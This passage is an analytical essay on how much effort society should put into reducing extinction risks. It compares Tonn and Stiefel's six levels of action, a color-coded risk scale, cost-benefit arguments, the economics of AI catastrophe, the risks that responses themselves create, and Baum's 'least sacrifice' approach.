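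A single number has the same problem. Applying Leslie's 0.07% a year for 1,000 years amounts to drawing two identical flat curves, as if the evidence left nothing uncommitted. A range at least shows how much evidence is missing. That is a good argument for using ranges, but a weaker one for extending them over 1,000 years. Long curves are reasonable for asteroids, because the rate of impacts will hardly change in that time. For engineered viruses, curves that cover a few decades and are revised regularly would have more evidence behind them.

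## Choosing how much society should do

A society that accepts Tonn's limit of 10^-20 must act on an annual risk between 10^-6 and 10^-3, which is at least fourteen orders of magnitude higher. But it would also have to act on a risk a billion times smaller, so it can't use the limit to decide between paying for a few tax breaks and reorganizing its economy. Tonn and Stiefel set out the choices as six levels of action.

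At Level I, society does nothing. Level II involves minor tax incentives and deployment programs. Level III involves major programs, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment. Level IV involves projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project. At Level V, governments ration goods, control population and regulate by command. At Level VI, society is on an extreme war footing.

The biggest step is probably from Level IV to Level V. Up to Level IV, a government mostly spends money and changes prices, and people can live much as they did before. From Level V on, it decides what they may buy and perhaps how many children they may have.

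The level of action a society owes depends on its view of obligation as well as on the pattern of risk, so two societies facing identical risk curves could owe different amounts of effort. In the rising illustration from the last section, people in the first century face a total risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.13%, and people in the tenth face 0.8% to 8%, about sixty times as much. Someone who cares about fairness would object to that difference and want to act early, even if the present risk seemed tolerable. Someone who follows the "no regrets" principle from climate policy would support only measures that would be worth taking for other reasons, which probably means Level II or III. The aim of maintaining options could even count against the highest levels, because rationing and population control also take options away.

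### Matching levels to probabilities

To use the scale, a government needs to know which risks belong at which level. In *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) proposed a color code for extinction risks, like the Torino scale that astronomers use for asteroids. They matched the code's six colors to Tonn and Stiefel's six levels and chose the probabilities themselves.

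| Level | Action | Color | Extinction risk in the next 100 years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing | White | Below 0.00001% | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| II | Minor tax incentives, deployment programs | Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Asteroid impact |
| III | Major programs and public investment | Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Supervolcanic eruption |
| IV | Manhattan-scale projects | Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Full-scale nuclear war |
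| V | Rationing, population control, command regulation | Red | 10% to 100% | Uncontrolled AI |
| VI | Extreme war footing | Purple | Imminent | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

Over a century, 10^-6 a year comes to 0.01% and 10^-3 a year to 9.5%. The lower end is therefore yellow and the upper end orange, and a thousandfold uncertainty shrinks to a choice between Levels III and IV. Turchin and Denkenberger made most of the bands this wide on purpose. They thought that estimates of extinction risk are good to an order of magnitude at best, and that the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. An asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth, they wrote, calls for nearly the same measures as one with a 25% chance. (Their own table puts the first at Level IV and the second at Level V.)

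Any banded scale has this problem at its edges. If the upper end were 0.11% a year instead of 0.1%, the risk over a century would pass 10% and the color would turn red. Leslie's estimate of 0.07% a year is orange, and the Oxford conference's estimate of 0.23% is red. Turchin and Denkenberger also put humanity's total risk in the red band, so on a literal reading of the table, governments should already have been rationing goods and controlling population in 2017.

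That reading also shows how loosely the levels fit particular dangers. Command regulation might help with uncontrolled AI, but it's hard to see how rationing or population control would. The levels measure the burden on society, and a heavier burden isn't necessarily more effective. Turchin and Denkenberger took more than probability into account. The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant, but they colored this risk white because it is so far in the future. They also let experts move a risk up or down by agreement, and suggested that a danger within the next five years or so might be raised by one color.

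The bottom of the table conflicts with Tonn's limit. The white band ends at 10^-7 a century, or 10^-9 a year, which is a hundred billion times the limit. A society that adopted both would, for example, have to call a risk of 10^-12 a year unacceptable but do nothing about it.

### Rules for acting on a range

A government with a range still has to pick one level of action. The comparison of three simple rules below is an illustration and doesn't come from the 2014 article.

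The government could act on the lower end of the probability range, which here means Level III, and respond only to dangers that the evidence positively supports. But the lower probability for a new technology may be close to zero only because nobody has studied it, and the government would then treat the technology as safe.

Acting on the upper end leads to Level IV. This is attractive because extinction is irreversible, but it treats ignorance as danger. With no evidence at all, the upper probability is 1, so any disaster that someone could imagine and nobody could rule out would justify the most drastic measures. Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar complaint in *Democratising Risk* about expected-value calculations, in which an enormous loss can dominate no matter how improbable it is. They suggest a plausibility threshold to keep resources away from fictional threats. A society using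 upper probabilities would need a similar threshold.

A weighted mix of the lower and upper ends gives a result close to the upper-end rule. With equal weights, the risk over a century is about 5%, which is still Level IV. Because the upper end is a thousand times the lower, the answer would fall to Level III only if the government gave the upper end less than about 1% of the weight.

Since so much depends on the upper end, it may be worth funding research on it before anything else. Whether there is time for this depends on the pattern of risk over time. In the widening example from the last section, the early risk is low, so spending a decade on research adds little danger. In the narrowing example, most of the danger comes early, and a government that waited for better evidence would delay action during the most dangerous period.

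### Asking what the effort achieves

The approaches described so far base the size of the response on the size of the risk, whereas cost-benefit analysis starts from what a response would achieve. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied it to a package of measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for engineered pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They judged that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

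Each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at $7 million or more, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discounted this at 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, which left $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on any premise about future generations.

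The estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points is the weak part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining all the worlds compatible with present evidence and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is a judgment, but the package would still break even if the true figure were about one in 1,600.

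With the same arithmetic, the choice between the two ends of a range looks much starker than it does in the color table. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, and with all 330 million Americans at stake, a program that halves the risk of extinction for a decade is worth about $5.8 trillion if the annual risk is 10^-3 and about $5.9 billion if it is 10^-6. If the program costs $400 billion, it is worth far more than its cost in the first case and far less in the second. Its expected benefit equals its cost if the government gives the upper end about 7% of the weight.

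Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.15% of American GDP a year, which looks like Level III. Yet they assume a 17% chance of a global catastrophe within a century, including a 10% chance from AI, and Turchin and Denkenberger's red band begins at 10%. They can accept such a high risk without endorsing drastic measures because they expect steeply diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. A measure that halves either chance removes half a percentage point. A second measure that halves the other removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the total risk. They also think the most effective measures are among those that pass the cost-benefit test. If they're right, going from Level III to Level VI would cost a great deal and reduce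 the risk rather little. The argument is weaker for a danger that spending can't do much to reduce, such as a race between governments to build a weapon, where a binding rule might be the only measure that works.

Shulman and Thornley also object to extreme sacrifice on political grounds. A government that counted every possible future life might cut pensions, medical care and parks for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens' moral commitments set the budget for goods that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges for survivors. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. This is where they differ most from Tonn. If people owe something to later generations, their willingness to pay doesn't determine how much they owe.

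Economic analysis doesn't always favor modest spending. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do all economically valuable work and makes consumption grow by 30% a year, but has a 10% chance of killing everyone at once. They find that a benevolent planner would give up 87.5% of consumption, every year and forever, to remove that chance. With the utility function they use for this result, the share s worth giving up satisfies

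1 − s = e^(−0.1 × (ln C + g/r)),

where 0.1 is the risk, C is today's consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, g is the growth rate and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, g/r is 10. Their results imply that ln C is about 10.8, so 1 − s is e^(−2.08), or 12.5%.

A value of 10.8 would make today's consumption about 47,000 times subsistence, which is hard to believe. If consumption were 50 times subsistence, the planner would give up 75% of it, or 43% if growth were 5% instead of 30%. Even giving up 43% would resemble a war economy. But all these figures are upper limits, because they assume that the sacrifice would bring complete safety, which no known program offers.

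The planner could also decline to build the AI. That choice depends almost entirely on the coefficient of risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction in return for the growth. With 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept at most 0.28%, and with 2, about 0.001%. A ban on a dangerous technology would presumably be command regulation, which belongs to Level V, though it might disrupt ordinary life much less than rationing would.

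### When the response is dangerous

The higher levels also carry what Cremer and Kemp call response risk, the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. They worry particularly about emergency powers, which governments adopt to protect institutions in a crisis and often keep afterwards. The larger the threat, the easier these powers are to justify. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and much of its surveillance system still rests on it. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp doubt that such changes made anyone safer. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive could use more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster.

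The study is suggestive, but countries that give their executives such powers may differ in other ways that make disasters deadlier. The nuclear example is more relevant because it concerns a threat that some people thought could end humanity, but it is only one case and doesn't show that every large effort goes wrong. A Manhattan-scale vaccine program, for instance, needs money and laboratories, not emergency rule. The warning applies mainly to Levels V and VI, whose descriptions include coercion.

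Response risk also weakens the case for acting on the upper end of a range to be safe. If the true annual risk is 10^-3, a war footing that removed half of it would be worthwhile even if it added an extinction risk of 10^-4 a year, for example by making war between rival governments more likely. If the true risk is 10^-6, the same policy would make extinction about a hundred times more likely. A government would therefore need much better evidence that the danger is real at Level VI than at Level III, where the worst result of misjudging the range is probably wasted money.

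### Starting with the least sacrifice

Tonn and Stiefel had asked how much society should sacrifice in response to a given risk. Baum (2015) replied in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that in practice it is better to begin with the actions that require the least sacrifice, because many people care little about the distant future. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved a century from now at 8% a year, so one life saved today counted as much as about 2,200 saved then. Appealing to obligations over 1,000 years won't persuade such people, but other reasons might. Efficient buildings save money as well as reducing emissions, and better public health services help in ordinary outbreaks, whether or not a pandemic could ever threaten the species.

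Baum thought that actions with such near-term or unrelated benefits could deal with much of the total risk, "probably a large majority". He had not measured how much each action would reduce the threats he surveyed, and he called for research to do so. He also observed that economists had spent decades calculating the best carbon tax while most of the world charged nothing. The carbon tax is the standard example of Level III, in the middle of the scale of effort, but Baum listed a high one among the most aggressive environmental policies, and it can still be more than voters will accept.

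Actions at the other end include permanently blockading island nations against disease and drilling around supervolcanoes to draw off their heat. Baum suggests that sacrifices close to a war footing might be justifiable only by their benefits to the far future. This holds for remote or improbable dangers, but not for all dangers. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit in three years, people who cared only about themselves and their children would have good reason to accept Level VI. Turchin and Denkenberger reserve that level for emergencies of this kind.

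Baum advises society on where to begin, so it could follow that advice and still accept Tonn and Stiefel's view of how far it must go. The two conflict only when society has taken all the easy measures and the risk is still above the limit. Baum, too, would then appeal to the far future.

### After 2014

Baum used the article for its levels of action, as did Turchin and Denkenberger, and both papers appeared in *Futures*, where Tonn and Stiefel had also published. Turchin and Denkenberger dropped the 1,000-year horizon because they thought no one could usefully forecast more than a century ahead. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge Baum's argument that the case for prevention needn't rest on the far future, and Growiec and Prettner cite Shulman and Thornley in turn. These later writers took up Baum's objection rather than the six levels.

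Tonn and Baum edited the 2015 special issue of *Futures* in which Baum's reply appeared. In their editorial, *Introduction* (Baum and Tonn, 2015), they wrote that researchers had concentrated on the ethics and probability of catastrophes and paid less attention to confronting them. They thought only "crude generalizations" were possible about which actions would work best. They didn't cite the 2014 article, though their reference list was short.

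Several papers in the issue examined specific measures. Nick Beckstead doubted that refuges were good value, because isolated populations already exist and few catastrophes would leave a refuge both intact and needed. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce calculated that if agriculture failed worldwide, people could live for at least five years on foods such as mushrooms grown on dead trees and bacteria fed on natural gas. A government could use these findings at almost any level of effort.

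In 2018 Tonn published an article on the institutions needed to meet obligations to future generations. His book *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* followed in 2021.
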